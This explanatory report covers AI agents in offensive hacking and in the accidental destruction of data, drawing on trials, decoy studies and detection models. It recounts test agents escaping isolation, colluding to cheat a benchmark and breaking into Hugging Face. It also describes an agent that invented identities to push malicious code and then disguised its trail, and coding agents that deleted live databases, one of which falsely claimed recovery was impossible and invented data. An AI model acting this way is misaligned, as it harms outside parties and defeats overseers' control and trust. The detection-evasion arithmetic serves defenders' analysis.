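If the agent in the 50-step task gets each of 49 steps right 90 percent of the time but can never do the remaining one, it will never finish on its own. A person who can see which step failed but cannot do it will not finish the task either. An expert can do that step by hand and leave the rest to the agent, which needs about 54 attempts in total to complete them. A systematic deficit like this therefore protects against unsupervised agents and unskilled operators, but only weakly against experts.

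UK AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a randomised trial on how unskilled an operator must be for the margin to hold. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people were given hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, but the trial excluded expert hackers because UK AISI wanted to know about less skilled attackers.

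Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest of three complete attacks, it raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the gains in completed attacks were generally too small to rule out chance. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped novices most with the first questions, which suggests that the chatbots helped them get started more than finish. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of that half had to ask at least three more times.

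In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same research group (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the operator did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding. Participants in the earlier trial, including some with a background in cybersecurity, had eight hours and mostly failed.

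The later test was not a randomised trial, and both the models and the way people used them had changed, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from newer models and how much from letting them act directly. It does show that a safety margin against novices can disappear within months without the novices learning anything. The challenges also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need people who can detect and respond to attacks.

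In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ten professionals and several agent systems looked for weaknesses in a large university network. One agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82 percent of its submissions were valid, so about two of its eleven were wrong. Existing agent systems did worse than most of the professionals, and agents generally raised more false alarms than people did.

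Competitions give some idea of how experts and agents perform together, but teams choose whether to use AI, and the better teams may simply be the ones that do. In a three-day contest in November 2025, teams using agents under human supervision competed against 958 teams without AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, the AI-assisted teams as a whole completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many. Less skilled teams had weaker results. These figures come from Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest and has a commercial interest in human skill. At another of its contests in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while weaker teams mostly did not, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

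Skilled operators help agents partly by knowing when to give up on an idea. The Israeli technology site CTech describes an experiment in which agents did well with clear human guidance. With less guidance, their success rate fell sharply and each successful break-in cost two to two and a half times as much. Some agents spread their effort over many lines of attack without pursuing any of them properly. Others kept trying variations of a method that had already failed, whereas human researchers tend to recognise a dead end fairly quickly. More retries would not have helped those agents much, but an experienced operator could have redirected them with a brief instruction.

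In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants with little expertise often went "answer shopping", generating one answer after another and hoping one would work. Other novices asked the agent to explain things, kept going after failures and used what they had learned in their next requests. They scored higher than other beginners and reported solving challenges they could not have solved otherwise. An agent can therefore teach a beginner some of the skill needed to correct it, so its unreliability may protect only briefly against harm by a persistent novice.

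The security writer Bruce Schneier expects skill to matter less and less. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security), he compares AI systems to the ready-made hacking tools that let "script kiddies" carry out attacks they did not understand. He agrees that all AI systems still do better in the hands of skilled attackers, but worries that more and more of them can attack with minimal prompting, and that people who never trained in a profession have not learned its rules either. The RAND retest supports his view on tasks of moderate difficulty. A few months earlier, the unskilled attacker in the FortiGate campaign still failed against competent defences.

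The missing ability can also come from another model. In the RAND retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that a different model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. No person had to understand the earlier work. The FortiGate attacker tried something similar by hand, asking a second AI service for a new plan when they could not get further inside a network. A second model is of little use if it lacks the same ability.

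## Attacks on monitored networks, where a mistake can end the attempt

The operators in both campaigns could repair their agents' mistakes only while they still had access to a victim's network. An exploit writer who crashes a private copy of a browser can restart it, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access. Intruders can also rarely rehearse the whole attack, because outsiders rarely have a copy of a company's network.

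Heelan sets two conditions for replacing skilled people with tokens, and he lists a third property, whether a mistake can end the attempt. If an agent can find a solution offline and then use it, spending more on tokens should produce more solutions. If it has to search inside the real environment, where some actions end the search for good, he thinks tokens may not replace skill so easily. Getting into a network, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out all belong to this second group. One wrong action can alert the defenders, who throw the agent out, and it may expose the whole operation.

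He compares the intruder to the engineers who keep a company's live systems running. They can't try things at random either, because an action such as deleting the production database does permanent damage. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work, which he took as a hint that models could not yet automate the later parts of a break-in. If companies begin selling agents that do this work using general-purpose models, he proposed treating that as an early sign that the same models can probably do many of the hacking tasks too.

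The sign is useful because it is public, and hackers do not publish their success rates. But it may come late, because employers need far more reliability than intruders do. Agents could be good enough for intrusions well before anyone could sell them as administrators.

### Succeeding before the defenders notice

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance $p$, that it gets the agent caught and shut out with chance $d$, and that otherwise it fails harmlessly and the agent tries again. To succeed on a given attempt, the agent must first have failed harmlessly on all the earlier ones. Adding up the possibilities gives the chance of eventual success:

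$$p\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p-d)^k=\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

If $p$ is 5 percent and $d$ is 1 percent, the agent eventually succeeds 83 percent of the time. If $d$ is 20 percent, it succeeds only 20 percent of the time. Enough retries would make success practically certain if there were no risk of detection, but with that risk the chance of success can't exceed $p/(p+d)$, however many times the agent retries.

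The chance that an agent eventually breaks in depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $d$, so its failure rate alone is a poor guide to the danger. An agent that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts and gets caught on 0.1 percent will eventually break in 91 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds on 30 percent and gets caught on 30 percent will break in half the time. The first agent is more dangerous, even though it looks far worse in an ordinary test and needs about 91 attempts on average before it either breaks in or gets caught.

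The risk of detection also adds up over a long intrusion. If an attack has five stages and the agent has an 83 percent chance of getting through each, it completes all five about 40 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance at each stage, it completes all five about three times in ten thousand. This favours defenders, who may have several opportunities to catch the same intruder. In practice the chances change during the attack, because the agent learns the network and a first suspicious event may alert the defenders.

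### What the intruder loses

In the formula, detection ends the attempt, but how much the attacker loses can vary. The attacker may lose one victim and move on to the next, or the defenders may learn enough to expose the tools, accounts and servers the whole campaign depends on, or even the people behind it.

Take an attacker with a 20 percent chance of breaking into each target before the defenders notice. If detection costs only that target, ten targets give an 89 percent chance of at least one break-in. If the first detection ends the campaign, the chance stays at 20 percent however many targets are on the list. In between, suppose that a detection exposes the whole campaign with chance $q$ and otherwise costs one target. Writing $w$ for the chance of success per target, and assuming that the attacker never runs out of similar targets, the chance of at least one break-in is

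$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)q}.$$

With $w$ at 20 percent, this comes to 50 percent if one detection in four exposes the campaign, and 71 percent if one in ten does. Defenders can therefore reduce the danger without catching more intruders, by sharing what they learn so that each detection is more likely to expose the campaign. Indicators of compromise serve this purpose, but Anthropic left them out of its report on GTG-1002.

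The FortiGate attacker was near the end of this range where a mistake matters least, since it could keep scanning other organisations after failing against one. GTG-1002 was more exposed, because Anthropic noticed the group through its use of Claude and so uncovered its attacks on many organisations at once. An AI company can detect attackers this way only when they use models that it hosts itself.

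### How noticeable agents are

The security company Horizon3 ran the largest test of whether agents give themselves away, using decoys. These are fake passwords, files or server pages that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so touching one sets off an alarm. The company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises the study, by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 models 174 items of the kind an intruder sees while exploring a network. Each item mixed harmless, vulnerable and deceptive elements, and the models chose what to attack. The models fell for the decoys 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 human hackers in an earlier study.

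The models often suspected a trap and attacked it anyway. When a model identified bait in its reasoning, it still took the bait 73 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in 10 percent, yet they took the bait at similar rates, 73 and 68 percent.

If a model and a human each encountered three decoys and responded to them as the test subjects did, the model would get past all three about 1 percent of the time and the human 25 percent. But the test used written questions, so choosing a suspicious item had none of the consequences it would have in a live attack. The models also went wrong mostly in what they did after recognising a trap, and the next generation of models might overcome that weakness more easily than a missing ability.

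Against AI agents, decoys are also useful only as alarms. Decoys reduced attacks on real weaknesses by 22 percent among the human hackers, but their effect on the models was not statistically detectable. The models correctly identified real weaknesses 78 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the humans. An agent may therefore attack a decoy and still steal the valuable data.

In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, claims that good decoys and quick containment can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He also warns that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception, and urges companies to keep repairing flaws and limiting access. Horizon3 sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in these conclusions.

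The newspaper also reports a test of ten leading models by Ensign InfoSecurity, another security company. All ten got into the test system, a step Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. This is evidence about $p$ rather than $d$, but the two are connected, because an agent that needs many attempts to move between machines gives defenders more to notice. The Straits Times does not report how many attempts each model made or whether anyone was watching for them.

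UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives direct but less encouraging evidence about detection. Staff tested agents on a copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the original, and gave them an ordinary researcher's access. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens. The basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. The more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' permissions. So $d$ depends heavily on what the defender has installed, and many organisations have less installed than a government security institute does.

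AI models may not yet be good enough to catch AI intruders by themselves. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the security company Simbian tested 11 leading models on finding traces of 105 attack procedures. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the traces in every category of attack, and none did. Simbian sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that models alone are not enough.

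An alarm also does little good without a response. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave several AI attack systems two hours each in a controlled network. Decoys connected to controls that automatically responded to the intruder cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent compared with no decoys, and simple decoys cut it by less. Booz Allen was testing its own approach to defence, but the difference between the two kinds of decoy is plausible, because an intruder can carry on if nobody responds to the decoy's alarm.

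Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, had AI agents attack networks that another AI agent was defending. The defender had a 30-minute head start, monitoring software and the power to lock accounts and isolate machines. In all ten runs on a simulated company network, the attackers still compromised between two and twelve machines. In all ten runs on a simulated military network, the defender held out or neither side won. Changing the defender's model did not change which network fell.

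The military network may have been safe mainly because it was hard to attack. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over that network completely, compared with four hours for the company network. The runs in this study lasted about six hours. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before time was up. Some of these researchers work for a company that develops such agents. Their results at least give reason not to assume that a live defender will stop an agent it has a good chance of noticing.

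### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, both without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had confined the agents to isolated environments, but some got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks, and broke into its systems.

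Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for METR, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The attack grew out of their efforts to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined it, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises.

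Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events. After reconstructing the intrusion, the company later put the figure at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents carried out 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on Sunday, about two thirds of the total.

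David Mytton, the head of a security company, writes in a column for SC Media that most of the agents' attempts failed, but he gives no count. He argues that a human attacker could not have kept following dead ends for days, whereas the agents could. He also stresses that Hugging Face thought a capable human could have found the same flaws. If he is right, the agents got in less because they were unusually skilled than because they could keep trying after so many failures.

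The attack still did considerable damage. OpenAI says its agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The only customer content they reached was five datasets related to such tests, according to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Thieves looking for money or secrets might have gone further.

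OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before and after the attack:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network and set off an alert | On-call staff advised that OpenAI need not stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Crashed an internal software server, which they had taken over | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
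| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt server | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Set off another alert at OpenAI | OpenAI began to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the test |

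OpenAI stopped the test 23 days after the first alert and a week after the break-in had ended. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it then contacted Hugging Face to have some exposed credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

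Hugging Face did better, but probably not in time to prevent much. Its AI-based monitoring connected separate signals and flagged the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July the company wrote that this had happened "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, the day of the last recorded action. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. When it investigated, safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines.

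The agents carried out about 12,700 actions between 11 and 13 July. They had at least an even chance of getting through that many only if each action carried no more than about a 1 in 18,000 risk that someone would notice and shut them out. The true figure can't be known from a single intrusion, and one alarm may cover hundreds of related actions. But Hugging Face noticed the agents, as OpenAI had weeks earlier, so they were not especially hard to detect. They succeeded because the response came too late or did not go far enough.

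A delay between detection and response can be added to the formula. Suppose that after the defenders notice an intruder, it can make $m$ more attempts before anyone shuts it out. Its chance of eventual success is then

$$w+(1-w)\bigl(1-(1-p)^m\bigr),\quad\text{where } w=\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

With $p$ at 5 percent, this gives:

| Chance of detection per attempt | Shut out at once | After 5 more attempts | After 20 more attempts |
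|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 87% | 94% |
| 5% | 50% | 61% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 38% | 71% |

A defender who notices one attempt in five but takes twenty attempts to react is worse off than one who notices one in twenty and reacts after five. Agents make this delay more harmful because they work fast. The Straits Times reports that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, described an attacker who used an AI model to break into a company's network in under ten hours. Palo Alto Networks estimated that several human attackers would have needed around two weeks. A team that reviews its alarms every morning might have caught the humans halfway through, but could have missed the AI-driven attack entirely.

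OpenAI's shutdown on 5 July ended only the agents' first route. OpenAI restarted its tests two days later, and within a day agents had found another way out through the rebuilt server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the server. Shutting out one agent does little if others can continue its work, and a defender may have to remove everything the first one stored.

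The agents' inability to do their assigned work gave no protection either, because they looked for other ways to get a correct answer. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

OpenAI's public products would not necessarily behave this way. The company says that in preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of those products. It also says that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims come from the company responsible and describe what would have happened, which is hard for outsiders to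 check. The new monitoring addresses the weakness of 27 June, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

A human burglar also has to consider prison. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Legal risk can deter OpenAI, which runs the agents and did not intend the attack, but it had no evident effect on the agents that carried it out.

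### Rare behaviour in a large number of runs

Eight days after OpenAI stopped its test, UK AISI discovered its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a simulated network attack. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

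In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

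Behaviour that occurs in fewer than one run in ten is easy to overlook in a small test. The actions were also concentrated in one model. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that acted this way in one run out of ten would have a 39 percent chance of not doing so in nine runs.

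The attempt to plant malicious code was rarer still. If such an event has a 1 in 122 chance of happening in each run, the chance of seeing it in ten runs is 8 percent. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, which was not entirely true, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A company that runs a model a million times should expect behaviour that its tests never showed, and more runs mean that more real people have to notice and refuse such attempts.

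As in OpenAI's test, difficulty seems to have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. UK AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. It is also unsure how far the agents believed the people they were dealing with were part of a simulation.

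The maintainer's refusal blocked only one approach to one project. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Staff stopped the attempt after an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test machine. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

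Even so, the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. The alert came from the institute's general network monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch this test as it ran. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

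## Production data destroyed by mistake

An agent that a company puts to work on its own systems has access from the start, so it doesn't have to get past any defences as an intruder would. One wrong command can destroy live data even if nobody meant any harm.

### The SaaStr database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which nobody at SaaStr had expected, so the agent was experimenting on live records.

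Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze" to stop all changes. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only in its instructions, and the service did not enforce it. After some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted the live data, which covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked at the empty results and destroyed months of work, though Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause.

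The agent also told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. But Lemkin tried the rollback and got the data back, as he wrote on 19 July in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit had already explained in its introductory documentation that a rollback reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, he might have made a recoverable loss permanent. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

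On 20 July Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. By his account, the agent broke his freeze again seconds later.

Within 72 hours of the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that each app would have separate development and live databases, with the agent kept in the development one by default. Replit would also improve rollbacks, give the agent access to Replit's documentation and add a mode for planning with the agent without changing anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases are the stronger protection, because they work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

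Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation when it was still in beta. Replit's current documentation says that a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default, and that users must restore a live database separately. A user who remembers only that a rollback recovered Lemkin's data could therefore run one today and not get the live data back.

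### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the live database, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

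The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the command directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but its own engineer Abdelwahab concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the process did not make clear which one to choose. A person deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but Railway's API, which programs use, deleted it immediately with no way to undo it.

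TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS began to rebuild what it could by hand. Its founder, Jer Crane, thought he had lost three months of reservations. He says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers cannot operate without the software. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive heard about the case and restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters. Crane said the deletion had wiped PocketOS's own backups, but Abdelwahab says they had only appeared to be unavailable.

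The two incidents compare as follows:

| | SaaStr on Replit, 2025 | PocketOS on Railway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | The only database, which held live data | Everything in the account, through a token it found |
| Barrier before deletion | A written instruction | None in the API |
| Way to undo | Rollback, which the agent wrongly ruled out | 48 hours in the dashboard, nothing in the API |
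| How the data came back | The customer ran the rollback | The host restored it |
| Main change afterwards | Separate databases, with the agent kept off the live one | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API |

PocketOS, unlike Replit, already separated its testing and live systems, but the token gave access to both. In each case, a technical limit on the agent's access would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided.

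Both agents had also hit an obstacle just before they deleted the data, much as OpenAI's agents turned to Hugging Face when they could not solve their tasks. Agents that often get stuck are therefore not safer in this respect. Being weak at long tasks does not prevent this kind of harm either, because deleting a database can take a single command.

### One loss in many actions

Suppose that each action an agent takes has a chance $e$ of destroying something that nobody can restore. Over $N$ actions, the chance of at least one loss follows from the pass@k formula, with a destructive mistake in place of a success:

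$$1-(1-e)^N\approx 1-\exp(-eN).$$

If one action in 100,000 is destructive, an agent that takes 100,000 actions has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one loss. A hundred agents taking a thousand actions a day each would take 100,000 actions in a day.

| Chance of a destructive mistake per action | 10,000 actions | 100,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
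| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk of a destructive mistake over 100,000 actions to 1 percent, the company needs the rate of such mistakes to be no more than about one in ten million actions.

Retries only add to the risk of losing data, because a later success does not bring the data back. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at a job and destroys data on one in a thousand. If it retries until it succeeds, the chance that it destroys data first is $0.001/(0.5+0.001)$, or about 0.2 percent. For an agent that succeeds on only 5 percent of attempts and destroys data at the same rate, the chance is about 2 percent, because it needs about ten times as many attempts.

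The formula wrongly assumes that every action carries the same risk. Reading a file destroys nothing, while an agent that has a deletion command and a broken login may be very likely to make a serious mistake. The total risk depends mostly on how often agents get into situations like the second.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate, for Anthropic's customers only, of how often agents take irreversible actions. It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) that agents made through Anthropic's public API. Claude rated each call from its context, including the conversation so far, and judged 0.8 percent of them to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

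By that measure, an agent that takes 1,000 actions takes about eight irreversible ones on average. Most of these, such as sending a company's emails, are presumably what the user wanted, so the figure is not an estimate of $e$. It does suggest that having a person approve only the irreversible actions would take little work, at about eight approvals per thousand actions.

But someone has to recognise those actions beforehand. Replit's agent described a recoverable deletion as permanent. According to Crane, Cursor's agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the testing copy. Whether an action is irreversible often depends on backups and settings that don't appear in the conversation, so Claude's ratings could also be wrong in either direction.

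Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, but it checked the ratings against internal data where possible. Claude could not tell real actions from tests and simulations. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually undo an edit, so the share of irreversible actions could well be higher in finance or medicine.

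People can catch some mistakes before they take effect. Anthropic found that 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval, and that a person seemed to be involved in 73 percent. It expects actual human oversight to be lower, because Claude often overestimated people's involvement. People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones.

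Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns rather than 5. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is reasonable for work such as editing code, where a person can reverse a mistake an hour later. But nobody can be expected to interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds, so actions like that need approval or a delay.

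### Measuring how badly an agent fails

A company choosing an agent would want to know how much harm its failures do as well as how often it fails. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group whose consistency score penalizes erratic agents, describe two imaginary file-management agents that each complete 80 percent of their tasks and so score the same on an accuracy test. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

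The group therefore measures three things besides consistency. Robustness is whether an agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, covers how often it breaks rules set for the task and how bad the consequences are. The safety score is

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}),$$

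where a violation of low, medium or high severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, with good reason. An agent that breaks a rule on 10 percent of tasks, always with low severity, scores 0.975, and so does one that breaks a rule on 2.5 percent of tasks, always with high severity. A company with no backups should much prefer the first. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent.

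Predictability matters because a person can check the risky cases if the agent identifies them. The models' confidence has come to match their average success rate more closely. On τ-bench, the customer-service test, they have also improved at giving higher confidence to the tasks they get right. They have not improved at this on GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Most models cope well when a tool fails, but many still do worse when someone rephrases the instructions. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

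The safety results are more encouraging. On τ-bench the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. But another AI model judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors, running each five times for a total of 130 runs per model. A model that does something disastrous once in a thousand runs has only a 12 percent chance of doing it in 130. The test can show that agents break fewer rules, but not that disasters are rare enough for a company running agents at scale.

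For these distinctions to stop mattering in high-stakes work without human supervision, an agent would have to be between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accurate, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years, but the researchers expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They add that they may be wrong. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes the same argument to the US government about critical infrastructure and says no current agent is close to the reliability needed.

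The threshold doesn't account for the number of tasks or how much damage a failure does. At 99.9 percent accuracy, 100,000 tasks produce about 100 failures. If one failure in a thousand destroys data, the chance of losing data at least once is about 9.5 percent. An agent that is only 90 percent accurate fails about 10,000 times, but if one failure in a million destroys data, the chance is about 1 percent. The less accurate agent is less likely to destroy data, though its owner has many more mistakes to fix.

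### Backups instead of better agents

A company can reduce permanent data loss without waiting for better agents by keeping backups and limiting what an agent may touch. If one action in 100,000 destroys data and backups fail in one case out of a hundred, each action has a one in ten million chance of causing permanent loss. Over 100,000 actions, the chance of permanent loss is then 1 percent, compared with 63 percent without backups. Making the agent a hundred times less error-prone would have the same effect, but nobody knows how to do that quickly.

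Both companies recovered their data, which supports this argument. The incidents also show that it depends mainly on the agent being unable to destroy the backup along with the original. One command removed PocketOS's database and, by Crane's account, its backups, so those backups gave almost no protection. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* credits the recovery to a copy that the agent could not reach. It advises companies to store backups in a separate account or with a separate vendor, and to issue tokens that cannot delete anything.

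Delays also help. Railway now keeps data for 48 hours after any deletion through its API and delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Crane argues that confirmation steps are weaker if the agent can complete them itself. An agent that tries to delete a volume can presumably also type the volume's name. Crane proposes approval by text message or email, which works only if the agent has no access to the user's inbox.

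Deletion is relatively easy to correct because people notice it quickly. Lemkin also reported that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with invented data and created 4,000 records of fictional people. If nobody notices such errors for a month, a 48-hour delay is useless, and the newer backups contain the errors too. Backups also cannot reverse a payment or retrieve a confidential file sent to the wrong person. PocketOS went without its data for more than a day, even though the recovery itself took half an hour.

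The Princeton group does not reject the argument, and its submission calls rollback and undo especially critical where agents work without supervision, because nobody reviews their actions first. With good backups, a company can probably accept agents far less reliable than the 99.9 percent threshold for work on records it can copy. Backups do not justify lower reliability for actions whose effects reach outside the company.

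### Who bears the loss

A misuser's agent makes the same kinds of mistakes, and those that cannot be undone hinder the misuser when the misuser bears the loss. The agent might overwrite the only copy of some stolen files, or get caught and lose its access to a network. An extortionist who encrypts a company's data needs to be able to restore it, because a victim who learns that the data is gone for good has no reason to pay. Such a misuser needs an agent that rarely makes these mistakes, just as an employer does.

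Irreversibility helps the misuser when the victim bears the loss. A saboteur who wants to destroy a company's records needs to succeed only once, because stopping later attempts won't bring the records back. An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 may therefore be good enough. Even when an extortionist destroys the data by mistake and so loses the ransom, the victim has still lost the data.

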